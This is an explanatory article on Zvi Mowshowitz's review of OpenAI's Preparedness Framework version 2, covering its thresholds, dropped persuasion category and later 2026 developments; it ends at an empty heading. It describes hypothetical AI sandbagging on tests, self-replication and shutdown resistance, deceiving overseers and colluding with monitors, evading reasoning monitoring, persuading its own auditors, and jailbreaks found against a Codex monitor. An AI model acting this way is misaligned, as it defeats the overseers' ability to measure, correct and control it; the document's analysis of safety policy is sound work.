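# Zvi Mowshowitz's review of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025)

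## The framework, its two versions and the review

The Preparedness Framework is the policy under which OpenAI tests its AI models for severely dangerous capabilities and decides what safeguards they need. OpenAI published the first version, labelled a beta, on 18 December 2023 and replaced it with version 2 on 15 April 2025. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a further rewrite was under way, but OpenAI still applied the framework to a new model that September.

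Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who covers AI on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. He previously worked at the trading firm Jane Street Capital and played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally, and he is in the game's Hall of Fame. He published *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, his review of version 2, on 2 May 2025. Writing as an outsider, he quotes OpenAI's text, compares it with version 1 and argues with it passage by passage. Twice he passes on a correction to his reading of an unclear line ("I have been informed") without naming the source. Nothing else in the post suggests that he had access to OpenAI's internal material, so he is well placed to judge what the rules permit but much less able to judge how carefully OpenAI's staff apply them.

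### How version 1 worked

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and do AI research without human direction. Each category had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical.

The cybersecurity category shows how far apart the risk levels were. A model at Low could help attackers only with side tasks such as translation. A model at Medium could make skilled attackers substantially faster; OpenAI's example was cutting the time needed for key tasks by more than half. A model at High could, with tools but no human help, find and demonstrate valuable exploits against well-defended targets, or carry out a whole operation from a detailed plan. A model at Critical could write working exploits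 for previously unknown flaws in any software project, or devise and execute new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI called its levels speculative and expected research to refine them.

Every model received two scores in each category. For the "pre-mitigation" score, OpenAI promised to test the model without safeguards, including versions it had fine-tuned (trained further) for the misuse in question, to come close to the worst case it knew of. It would repeat these tests before, during and after training, and whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Effective compute measures the computing power behind a model and also counts gains in efficiency. For the "post-mitigation" score, OpenAI would run the same tests with the safeguards in place. Both scores went on the Scorecard, a frequently updated summary.

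OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation score was Medium or below in every category, and could develop it further only if that score was High or below in every category. OpenAI also had to strengthen its defences against theft of a model once the model's pre-mitigation score reached High, or once OpenAI forecast that it would.

Under the release rule, OpenAI could deploy a model with High capabilities if measures such as refusals or a restriction to trusted customers brought its score back to Medium. OpenAI did not explain in detail what would count as enough, so readers could interpret the requirement as they liked.

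OpenAI illustrated the process with a hypothetical example. Its Preparedness team, which runs the tests, discovers a better prompting technique and expects a model in training to reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. The team asks the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal body that assesses such evidence and advises the company's leadership, for an urgent review. The SAG and the chief executive accept the forecast. OpenAI stops training until mitigations can hold the risk at High. It also tightens security against new kinds of thief, and an outside audit confirms the result before OpenAI takes the model further.

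Normally, the Preparedness team would report monthly to the SAG, the leadership and the board of directors. The chief executive or a designee made the final decision, and the board could reverse it. OpenAI also committed to safety drills, recommended at least once a year, and to a continuous search for "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had yet identified. The company wrote that its own list of categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive".

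### The 2023 review

Mowshowitz responded within three days, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2023), and liked the document more than he had expected. He approved of OpenAI's plan to test at every doubling of compute, since its rival Anthropic had then committed to testing only at every fourfold increase. He also welcomed the separate limits for release and for further training, and the board's explicit power to overrule the chief executive, which gave it an option short of firing him. He valued the search for unknown unknowns because he thought the most important risks would probably come from them.

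Mowshowitz's main complaint was that the Critical thresholds were too high. In model autonomy, for example, a model reached Critical if it could survive and replicate in the wild with minimal instruction, escape through OpenAI's existing security, or do AI research fully autonomously. He called all three "five-alarm fires" and thought OpenAI should stop well before a model could do any of these. He also thought the High threshold for autonomy was too high. In several categories, High and Critical seemed to him "remarkably close in time or ability", which would leave little warning between the two.

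He also objected to the timing of the halt, because a company that stops only after training a model up to Critical already has a Critical model. He wanted OpenAI to stop when further training might plausibly take a model to Critical, and to base that decision on the model's score before mitigation.

The scoring left room for gaming. Mowshowitz treated the four levels as a numerical scale, with Low at 1 and Critical at 4. He could accept the release of a model securely at 2.0, but not one that engineers had adjusted until it tested at 2.9, though both would pass the same rule. The framework's value therefore depended on whether OpenAI followed its spirit as well as its letter. He also found no veto points in the structure, meaning groups whose consent a risky release would need. Despite these reservations, he judged version 1 "a large move in the right direction", especially if OpenAI did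 follow its spirit.

### What changed in version 2

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) opens with the company's reasons for revising it. The most important was that its models were getting close to posing severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. Until then, OpenAI wrote, even its most advanced models had been too weak to pose such risks, even without safeguards, so it had been able to rely on measuring capabilities. It now expected more dangerous models "soon", which would need safeguards that worked. This forecast held up. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated a model as Critical for the first time, in cybersecurity.

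OpenAI was also releasing models more often. Advances in reasoning, where a model works through a problem at length before answering, allowed improvements without a major new training run, and slow expert-led testing could not keep up. The company therefore wanted automated tests for every covered release, with periodic "deep dives" by experts to check that these measured the right things. It also cited the growing number of frontier developers and a year's experience with such policies at OpenAI and elsewhere, and credited Meta's framework with informing its new criteria for what to track.

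The announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), presented all this as a sharper focus and "stronger requirements". The two texts compare as follows.

| | Version 1 (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in scope | Hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or severe harm to or death of "many individuals" | The same sum, or death or grave injury of thousands of people |
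| Tracked Categories | Cybersecurity; CBRN threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical; AI self-improvement |
| Basis for tracking | A minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe OpenAI could reasonably envision | Five criteria: plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable |
| Other areas | A continuous search for unknown unknowns | Five Research Categories: long-range autonomy; sandbagging (underperforming on tests); autonomous replication and adaptation; undermining safeguards; nuclear and radiological |
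| Levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
| Release | Only at Medium or below after mitigation | At High, only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Further development | Only at High or below after mitigation | At Critical, a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls |
| Proof that safeguards work | A second run of the capability tests | An assessment of each safeguard, in a Safeguards Report |
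| Timing of tests | Before, during and after training, and at each doubling of effective compute | Before each covered release; during development where forecasts justify it |
| Rival developers | No provision | Competitor clause: OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them |
| Drills and outside checks | Drills, ideally every year; independent audits of test results | Drills a lower priority; outside testing where OpenAI thinks a release warrants it |
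| Final decision | Chief executive or delegate; board can reverse | The same |

OpenAI briefly justified several of these changes in a change log attached to version 2. It said it removed the Low and Medium levels because they had played no operational part in its work. Mowshowitz accepted that they had little effect on release decisions but was sorry to lose them, because they gave outsiders a scale for rating models. In 2023 he had used it to rate GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, at about 2.1 for cybersecurity and 1.5 for persuasion.

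The company also called its old method of checking safeguards "flawed", and it had a point. The method depended on running a capability test twice, so it could not measure the effect of identity checks and account monitoring, which may well stop an attacker but don't change a model's score. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework and now handles it through its usage policies and its investigations of misuse.

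"Do not rely on Appendix A as a changelog," Mowshowitz warned. "It is incomplete." Comparing the two texts shows he is right. The log doesn't mention the removal of unknown unknowns, the monthly report to the board, the trigger at each doubling of compute, or the promise that independent auditors would check the test results. The change to fine-tuning is subtler. In version 1, OpenAI promised to test model versions fine-tuned for misuse. Version 2 mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what OpenAI should do if it is going to release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The log describes the new passage on testing methods as "more detail".

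### The verdict on version 2

OpenAI published version 2 just before it released o3, a new reasoning model, and Mowshowitz was uneasy that the rules had changed so close to a major launch. He still began by thanking OpenAI for publishing its approach, as he says he always does. He thought the biological and chemical thresholds made more sense than the old ones. He was also glad that OpenAI now described in some detail what it would do with a model that reached High capability, and that it was open about its intentions.

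Mowshowitz had two general objections, and most of his detailed criticism follows from them. One is that the framework covers only specific, named and measurable threats. OpenAI will track a danger only after somebody has identified it and shown that it meets all five criteria, so a danger that nobody can yet describe or measure doesn't qualify. He thinks this approach fails against a system that knows more than the people trying to list what it might do.

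Mowshowitz's other objection is that OpenAI trusts layers of ordinary safeguards, an approach known as defence in depth, to handle models at High and, as he reads the document, probably at Critical too. He had suspected this in 2023, but had hoped that OpenAI would see the plan did not work once it had to write it down. "This did not happen," he wrote. He acknowledged that other developers were doing several of the things he criticised, but did not consider that an excuse.

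Outside reviewers disagreed about whether version 2 was an improvement. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new text "clearly better" than the old, with a more sensible structure and clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together, but still "totally inadequate", above all on misalignment, the risk that a model acts against what its developers or users intend. Mowshowitz largely agreed that version 2 was not good enough, but he concluded that it "still feels on net like a step backwards". He thought the added clarity did not make up for what OpenAI had removed, or for a plan that, as he read it, was to add safeguards when warning signs appeared "and then release anyway". He also thought the document dealt with severe harms from somewhat better models but did not take superintelligence seriously.

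## What OpenAI tracks and what it dropped

### The five criteria

Under version 2, a capability becomes a Tracked Category only if the risk it creates meets all five of OpenAI's criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** at least one believable scenario ends in casualties or economic damage on the scale that the framework calls severe harm.
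- **Net new:** without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** once the outcome occurs, people suffer the harm at once, or cannot avoid it because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI decided that three areas meet its criteria for tracking. In the biological and chemical category, a model reaches High if it gives people with basic technical training real help in making known weapons. In cybersecurity, it reaches High if it can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. In AI self-improvement, it reaches High if, relative to 2024, it boosts OpenAI's own research as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI separated self-improvement from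 the old model autonomy category because self-improvement could set off a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities that would be hard to follow.

Five more areas became Research Categories, which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. Persuasion is now in neither group.

### Persuasion against the criteria

In 2023 Aleksander Madry, who led OpenAI's Preparedness team, told a US Senate forum that "individualized persuasion" was one of the team's four priority areas of catastrophic risk. In version 1 of the framework, OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes so much human effort, and that a model could supply it at almost no cost. A model rated Medium could be as persuasive as a typical op-ed or a conversation with a randomly chosen person, and one rated High could be as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent". A Critical model could convince "almost anyone" to act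 on a belief "that goes against their natural interest". OpenAI described a Critical model as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states and extracting secrets.

In version 2, OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but did not name the criterion they fail. Mowshowitz could find only one technical explanation, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, though other criteria could also explain the exclusion.

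The best test case is a model that Version 1 would have rated Critical for persuasion, because it is the strongest case for keeping persuasion in the framework. The risk is plausible in OpenAI's sense, since OpenAI had described where such a model could lead. It is also net new, because no human propagandist can convince almost anyone of almost anything. And a model that could steer a government could certainly cause severe harm.

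Persuasion by weaker models less clearly meets the severity criterion, because the harm from a swung election is hard to measure in deaths or dollars. OpenAI's sentence on persuasion refers readers to its definition of severe harm, so severity may have been the company's main reason for dropping the category.

It is also doubtful that persuasion meets OpenAI's measurability criterion, which asks for a test that closely tracks the potential for severe harm. Researchers can measure how far a model moves opinions, but nobody has shown that a shift on a survey question closely tracks that potential. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive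 and xAI's Grok the least.

Finally, opinions usually change slowly and opponents can argue back, so most harm from persuasion is not instantaneous and can be remedied. Mowshowitz thinks this reasoning fails for a sufficiently persuasive model.

### The case for removal and the reply

OpenAI said it would handle persuasion by other means. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, forbids using its products to manipulate political views, and its usage policies restrict political campaigning and lobbying. The company also investigates misuse, including influence operations, and studies how its models affect users' emotional well-being. It added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards and state laws on content provenance (records of where a piece of media came from).

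Mowshowitz agrees that society has to help deal with persuasion risks, and that other teams at OpenAI can handle them at the Medium level. He doesn't think society could cope with a model at the Critical level, even if it knew in advance and tried, and he doesn't want OpenAI to pass on responsibility for the High level either. He also asked OpenAI's o3 about the argument for dropping persuasion. It called the argument "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended making persuasion at least a Research Category.

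His main reply is that the harm from persuasion may be hard to reverse. He had attacked Meta for proposing the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion, but he concedes that OpenAI has good reason to leave out a harm if people can deal with it after it starts. Victims of a cyberattack want to repair the damage, but the people who would have to undo successful persuasion may not try, "because you (and others) would be persuaded not to". A Critical model could presumably also convince people, and perhaps other AI systems, that it was not Critical. In his 2023 review, Mowshowitz had concluded that no interaction with such a model was safe and urged OpenAI to delete its weights if it ever built one. He thinks the problem starts well below that level.

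Other critics worried about more immediate dangers. Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions for Fortune in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, the day after version 2 was published. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI whose organisation TrueMedia makes tools against AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake to downgrade deception while models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at the Brookings Institution and elsewhere, said the decision ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children, people who know little about AI or those living under authoritarian governments. These concerns are serious, but they don't show that persuasion meets OpenAI's criteria. For instance, harm to individual children falls below the framework's severity threshold unless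 it is very widespread.

Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, complained more broadly that it would be troubling if companies gave risks less priority just as their systems got closer to posing them. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe took no side. He expected OpenAI to leave persuasion to regulators and society or handle it through its own usage rules, and noted that AI's persuasive power in politics was "still a contested issue".

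Some people defended the removal. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, whom Goldman and Kahn did not name, found it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through the terms of service. He said developers would struggle to test for it before release, and that it was a vaguer risk than help with a chemical attack. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, also thought the removal was right. He was still somewhat worried about models that manipulate or deceive, but much less about their ability to change people's views, which he thought had been OpenAI's focus.

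Version 1 put its tests for deception and social engineering under persuasion. Version 2 has no Tracked Category for either. Its Research Categories cover deception as a way for a model to undermine safeguards, and social engineering as part of long-range autonomy.

### What later experiments found

The best evidence on persuasive ability comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something neutral. Across the attitude experiments, AI moved opinions 8.2 percentage points further than ordinary members of the public did, 5.6 points further than the best performers from a persuasion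 tournament, 5.9 further than professional canvassers, and 4.6 further than elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes.

The AI's advantage came mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters they had coached for eight hours. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and the AI raised donations by 21 pence over the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased donations by about 7 pence.

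These models are past Medium by version 1's standards. Whether they have reached High is unclear because OpenAI never adequately defined "country-wide change agent". Mowshowitz had asked in 2023 for a definition that specified how many people a model could persuade, of what, and under what conditions. The models are still far from Critical, which requires convincing "almost anyone" to act against their own interests. Of the participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, which is a large share but far from almost everyone, and the researchers did not ask them to act against their interests.

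The evidence so far favours OpenAI on reversibility. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from human persuaders. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could strengthen belief as well as weaken it, but later corrections reversed the damage. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote the theories, so safeguards outside the Preparedness Framework can work.

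Still, in that study the researchers supplied the corrections. Mowshowitz worries about a world in which nobody wants to supply them or listen to them, and no experiment with current models can test that. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention that a misaligned AI might persuade the people who are supposed to audit it. Slow decay does little to reduce this danger, because the AI would need to convince only a few people, and only until they had approved it.

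Persuasion also seems much weaker in everyday use than in experiments that ask people to sit down and debate. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

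The three researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the threat to democracy, since a chatbot cannot force its users into an open debate. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) likewise found no evidence of superhuman persuasion in real-world use, although every political campaign and intelligence agency now has access to the technology. These findings are reassuring about elections in 2026, but they are weaker evidence about models more persuasive than today's, which Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to prepare for.

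### The return of "harmful manipulation"

In May 2026 OpenAI brought persuasion back into its published policies as "harmful manipulation". Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and EU legal requirements, lists this as one of four risks, alongside cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. The category covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

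OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing capability for each of the other three risks, but none for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" because it considers the area new, although it had already published four levels of persuasive capability in 2023. It also says that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing models beforehand.

This explanation is close to what the anonymous researcher told Fortune a year earlier. It does not depend on whether the harm is reversible, which suggests that Mowshowitz's guess about OpenAI's reasons was at best incomplete. It also does not address his practical complaint. Academics now test the persuasiveness of OpenAI's models, and the company could adopt their methods without proving that persuasion leads to mass death.

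### The Research Categories

OpenAI gave each Research Category a "potential response":

| Research Category | What it covers | Potential response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | For models at High or Critical in a Tracked Category, a report on safeguards against misalignment |
| Sandbagging | Performing differently on safety tests than in real use | Better testing methods, or a cautious estimate of the model's true ability |
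| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Surviving, copying itself, gaining resources and resisting shutdown | Make it a Tracked Category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceiving overseers, colluding with monitoring models or sabotaging safeguards | For models at High or Critical in a Tracked Category, safeguards that withstand this behaviour |
| Nuclear and radiological | Helping someone obtain or build such a weapon | Stronger safeguards, in consultation with the US government |

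Mowshowitz accepted the change to nuclear and radiological risks. He considers biological weapons by far the greatest of the CBRN threats and thought OpenAI was right to set priorities. OpenAI gave different reasons, saying that it cannot fully study nuclear weapons without classified information and that anyone building one would still need fissile material and specialised equipment. Mowshowitz was surprised that the company and the government had not yet solved the problem of access to classified information. The *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats OpenAI's explanation almost word for word, and its higher CBRN tiers describe only biological and chemical threats.

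Mowshowitz strongly disliked OpenAI's decision not to track long-range autonomy and autonomous replication. OpenAI said its threat models for both were not yet mature enough, which he thought was clearly wrong. He pointed to a report that week on RepliBench, a new benchmark, and read it as showing that models were close to replicating on their own. He thought his general objection to defending only against named threats applied most strongly to a system that can copy itself.

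OpenAI applied its criteria unevenly. It tracks self-improvement, whose consequences it calls "hard-to-predict", but does not track replication because it lacks a mature threat model. Its listed response to replication is to start tracking it, so OpenAI would still have to write the thresholds when it needed them. Mowshowitz suggested initial thresholds. A model would be at Critical, as in version 1, if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction, and at High if it could do so only with explicit instructions. Where OpenAI cannot yet measure a capability, he wants it to make a judgement anyway and treat the capability as High if it suspects it is High.

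Mowshowitz worries about sandbagging because it affects everything else in the framework. If a model hides what it can do, its biology and cybersecurity results are also wrong. OpenAI's fallback is a cautious upper estimate of the model's capabilities, which he fears will be too low when it matters.

Mowshowitz was scathing about OpenAI's approach to undermining safeguards. He asks why OpenAI would even consider releasing a model that has dangerous capabilities and is actively working against its safeguards. He can accept AI control, the practice of containing a model that may be working against its developers, as an extra layer of defence, but calls it "madness" as the main plan. His objection is right about a model that tries to sabotage its safeguards unprompted. But OpenAI's category also includes models that are only able to do so, for example when testers instruct them to. A capable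 model may well have that ability without being inclined to use it, and in that case it is sensible to make the safeguards strong enough to withstand it.

Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch welcomed the Research Categories but doubted that OpenAI had a real plan for models that undermine safeguards. He also found it unclear whether and when OpenAI would measure any of these capabilities. The company's promise to publish test results covers only the Tracked Categories.

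OpenAI has since written down some of the levels that Mowshowitz asked for. The loss-of-control tiers in the *Frontier Governance Framework* start with a model that may subtly underperform on tests when told to. At the second tier, a model can reliably evade many kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written-out reasoning. At the third, monitoring can no longer rule out that the model is escaping human control, and the model can gain resources despite active countermeasures. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and says they may change substantially. Still, it was able to describe degrees of sandbagging, evasion and resource acquisition before settling on how to measure them.

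### Unknown unknowns

It bothers Mowshowitz for the same reason that OpenAI dropped unknown unknowns. Under version 2, OpenAI reviews its Tracked Categories periodically and when it learns something significant. He sums up the new method for handling unknown dangers as "revise the framework once they become known". He says version 1 instead treated them as a threat category before anyone had identified them.

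That gives version 1 too much credit. OpenAI had promised to search for unknown unknowns, but it never set risk levels for them, so no model could count as too dangerous to release on that ground. Stein-Perlman was glad OpenAI dropped the section, writing in AI Lab Watch that it "never made sense and OpenAI ignored it".

In 2023 Mowshowitz suggested adding one or two categories based on some mix of a model's raw capability, intelligence and economic value. He wanted them to cover unknown unknowns and the pressure people might feel to hand decisions over to the AI. He scored GPT-4 Turbo 2.2 out of 4 for unknown unknowns, higher than he scored it in any of the four official categories. OpenAI could have used such a score to require more caution with a very capable model even when no specific test showed a danger. Neither version of the framework has anything like these categories.

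## What happens when a model crosses a threshold

### From first tests to a release decision

Under version 2, OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release. It also tests any AI agent that substantially advances what its systems can do, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it.

The first tests are automated. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chooses in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. Testers use the model's strongest settings and a variant that almost never refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. For example, one biology test has 322 questions about laboratory problems in virology. OpenAI set its indicative threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an 80th-percentile expert. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 56%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).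 With refusals counted as correct answers, Astra passed three of the four tests for High in biology, and OpenAI treated it as High.

Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report for the SAG. The SAG can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a deep dive, which may involve expert attackers, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. The SAG weighs all the evidence, so a test score alone doesn't determine its conclusion.

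If the model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI lists the plausible ways it could lead to severe harm and chooses safeguards against each. It also decides how to measure each safeguard and what result is good enough. OpenAI puts all this in a Safeguards Report, with an estimate of the remaining risk. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release. The SAG aims to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The company's leadership makes the decision.

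Mowshowitz liked OpenAI's plan to test models under the conditions real attackers would face. He pointed out that a model that passes is then cleared only for those conditions, so he wanted OpenAI to state its assumptions with every rating and retest when they change. He accepted automated tests as unavoidable but called it "super unwise" to rely on them alone near a threshold. Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch wanted a safety margin. OpenAI concedes that its tests show only the minimum a model can do, but it doesn't say how much margin it will add for abilities that users may discover later.

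### Where the thresholds lie

| Category and level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, including by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Apply security controls; add safeguards against misuse before external release; add safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
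| Cybersecurity, Critical | Without human help, find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems and build working exploits for them; or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
| AI self-improvement, High | Help OpenAI's researchers as much as if each had a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Apply security controls |
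| AI self-improvement, Critical | Fully automate AI research, either as a superhuman research scientist or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt further development, on the same terms |

In biology, a Critical model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention.

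Mowshowitz thought the cybersecurity thresholds had hardly changed. He still suspected that the High threshold was too high, and that a model might pass quickly from High to Critical. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026 and designated a model as Critical on 1 September, less than seven months later.

Mowshowitz found the High threshold for self-improvement odd. He wrote that OpenAI would already have been very close to it in spring 2025 if the baseline were 2021 instead of 2024. He also noted that a model can give as much help as an assistant without being able to do the assistant's job, which is much harder. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) later used the harder standard, describing High as "equivalent to a performant mid-career research engineer". On that reading, a model could speed up research a great deal and still fall short. Astra solved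 78% of a set of 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix, and OpenAI still rated it below High.

Mowshowitz regretted the loss of the Low and Medium levels. Version 2 has a single status for everything below High, so Astra's rating doesn't show whether it narrowly missed the threshold or is far from it. OpenAI's published test scores partly make up for this, but readers have to interpret them.

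### The self-improvement backstop

Mowshowitz's sharpest criticism of the thresholds concerns the second route to Critical in self-improvement, the fivefold speed-up sustained for "several months". OpenAI's example is a step like the one from o1 to o3 taking four weeks, which would take 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would train three new generations before it recognised that it had crossed the threshold. That is about 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace.

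Mowshowitz also arrives at three generations, then raises this to at least four because each new model can speed up work on the next. If each generation took a fifth less time than the one before, for example, four would fit into 12 weeks. If GPT-6 were the first model to work this fast, OpenAI would notice at around GPT-9 or GPT-10, and he writes that at that point "your fate has already been decided."

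He adds that someone told him this condition is only a backstop. OpenAI expects to see a superhuman research scientist first. He thinks that is also far too late. Version 1 set a lower bar, which a model could reach by finding and confirming, on its own, a way to double the efficiency of computing power.

Mowshowitz argues that thresholds this high make sense only if OpenAI acts when it expects a model to reach them. Version 2 partly meets this condition, because OpenAI promises extra safeguards during development for any model it forecasts will reach Critical. But the framework's table of thresholds requires a halt only once a model reaches Critical.

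### A retreat, or no change at all?

Mowshowitz calls the new treatment of High models a "rather large retreat" on OpenAI's commitments, and a few lines later says it is "not a functional change". Both descriptions are defensible, because OpenAI can still release the same kinds of models but no longer has to meet the same written standard.

Version 1 required safeguards to bring a High model's score down to Medium, while version 2 requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Under both versions, OpenAI responds to a dangerous model by adding safeguards and releasing it. Mowshowitz had hoped OpenAI would conclude that it had to remove the dangerous capability itself unless someone invented better safeguards, but OpenAI wrote in version 2 that reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability".

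Version 2 weakens what OpenAI has to show. Outsiders could compare a model's test results with the old published Medium level, but "sufficiently minimize" has no level attached. When OpenAI announced version 2, it promised "stronger requirements" for what the phrase means in practice. The framework lists the kinds of argument OpenAI may use. For misuse, for example, OpenAI can argue that users cannot get harmful help out of the model, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. But the framework doesn't specify how strong the evidence for any of these must be.

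This was also Stein-Perlman's main reservation. He thought version 2 was better structured, but that it "isn't much of a commitment" without a stated level of assurance. He argued that any dangerous model should have safeguards that sufficiently minimise its risk, so readers learn nothing specific about High from the phrase.

Mowshowitz did not want to return to version 1's method, though, because a model could score Medium just by refusing the test questions. Safeguards usually work when someone simply asks a harmful question, but an attacker who knew a jailbreak, a way of getting round the refusals, could still use the model's High capabilities. Version 2 has better tests, but no published pass mark to replace version 1's clear one.

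OpenAI's release of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 shows how much version 2 leaves to judgement. Hired testers spent 1,375 hours attacking one of the model's monitoring systems and found six universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests. The UK government's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI still judged the risk sufficiently minimised, reasoning that such jailbreaks are hard to find and that people who use them face detection and account bans. That judgement may well have been right, but version 2 gives outsiders no standard for checking it.

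### Safeguards against the model itself

Mowshowitz and Stein-Perlman noticed a gap in the table of thresholds. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment only for models that reach High in cybersecurity. But it writes in an appendix that "several" of the Tracked Categories create risks from a model acting on its own. Mowshowitz couldn't see why a model that might be High in biology or self-improvement should be exempt from these safeguards.

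The gap is most striking for self-improvement, where the table requires only security controls at High, and these mainly protect the model from theft. Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI would let the public use anything short of a superhuman AI researcher. That slightly overstates it, because version 2 also requires adequate safeguards before any High model is released, though OpenAI doesn't say what those would be for self-improvement. It treats High in this category mainly as a warning that it must finish its safety and security investments before a model reaches Critical.

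Even where OpenAI requires these safeguards, it doesn't have to show that the model is aligned. For each plausible route to severe harm, it can rely on one or more of five claims:

- the model can't carry out tasks autonomously;
- it reliably applies human values;
- it reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm;
- people and other AI systems would catch it in time;
- it lacks the access it would need.

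Mowshowitz conceded that nobody can really object to releasing a model that cannot cause severe harm. He doubted that OpenAI could show that a model met this condition, and he replied "I don't believe you" to the claims about values and instructions.

Stein-Perlman said such claims are hard to prove because a scheming model, one that hides its aims from its developers, could behave well in tests and take a catastrophic action only rarely, after release. Testing a model's behaviour therefore provides little evidence that it isn't scheming. He still thought version 2 much better than version 1 on this subject, because it covered the danger from models that OpenAI uses internally. Version 1 had devoted one sentence to alignment.

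### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

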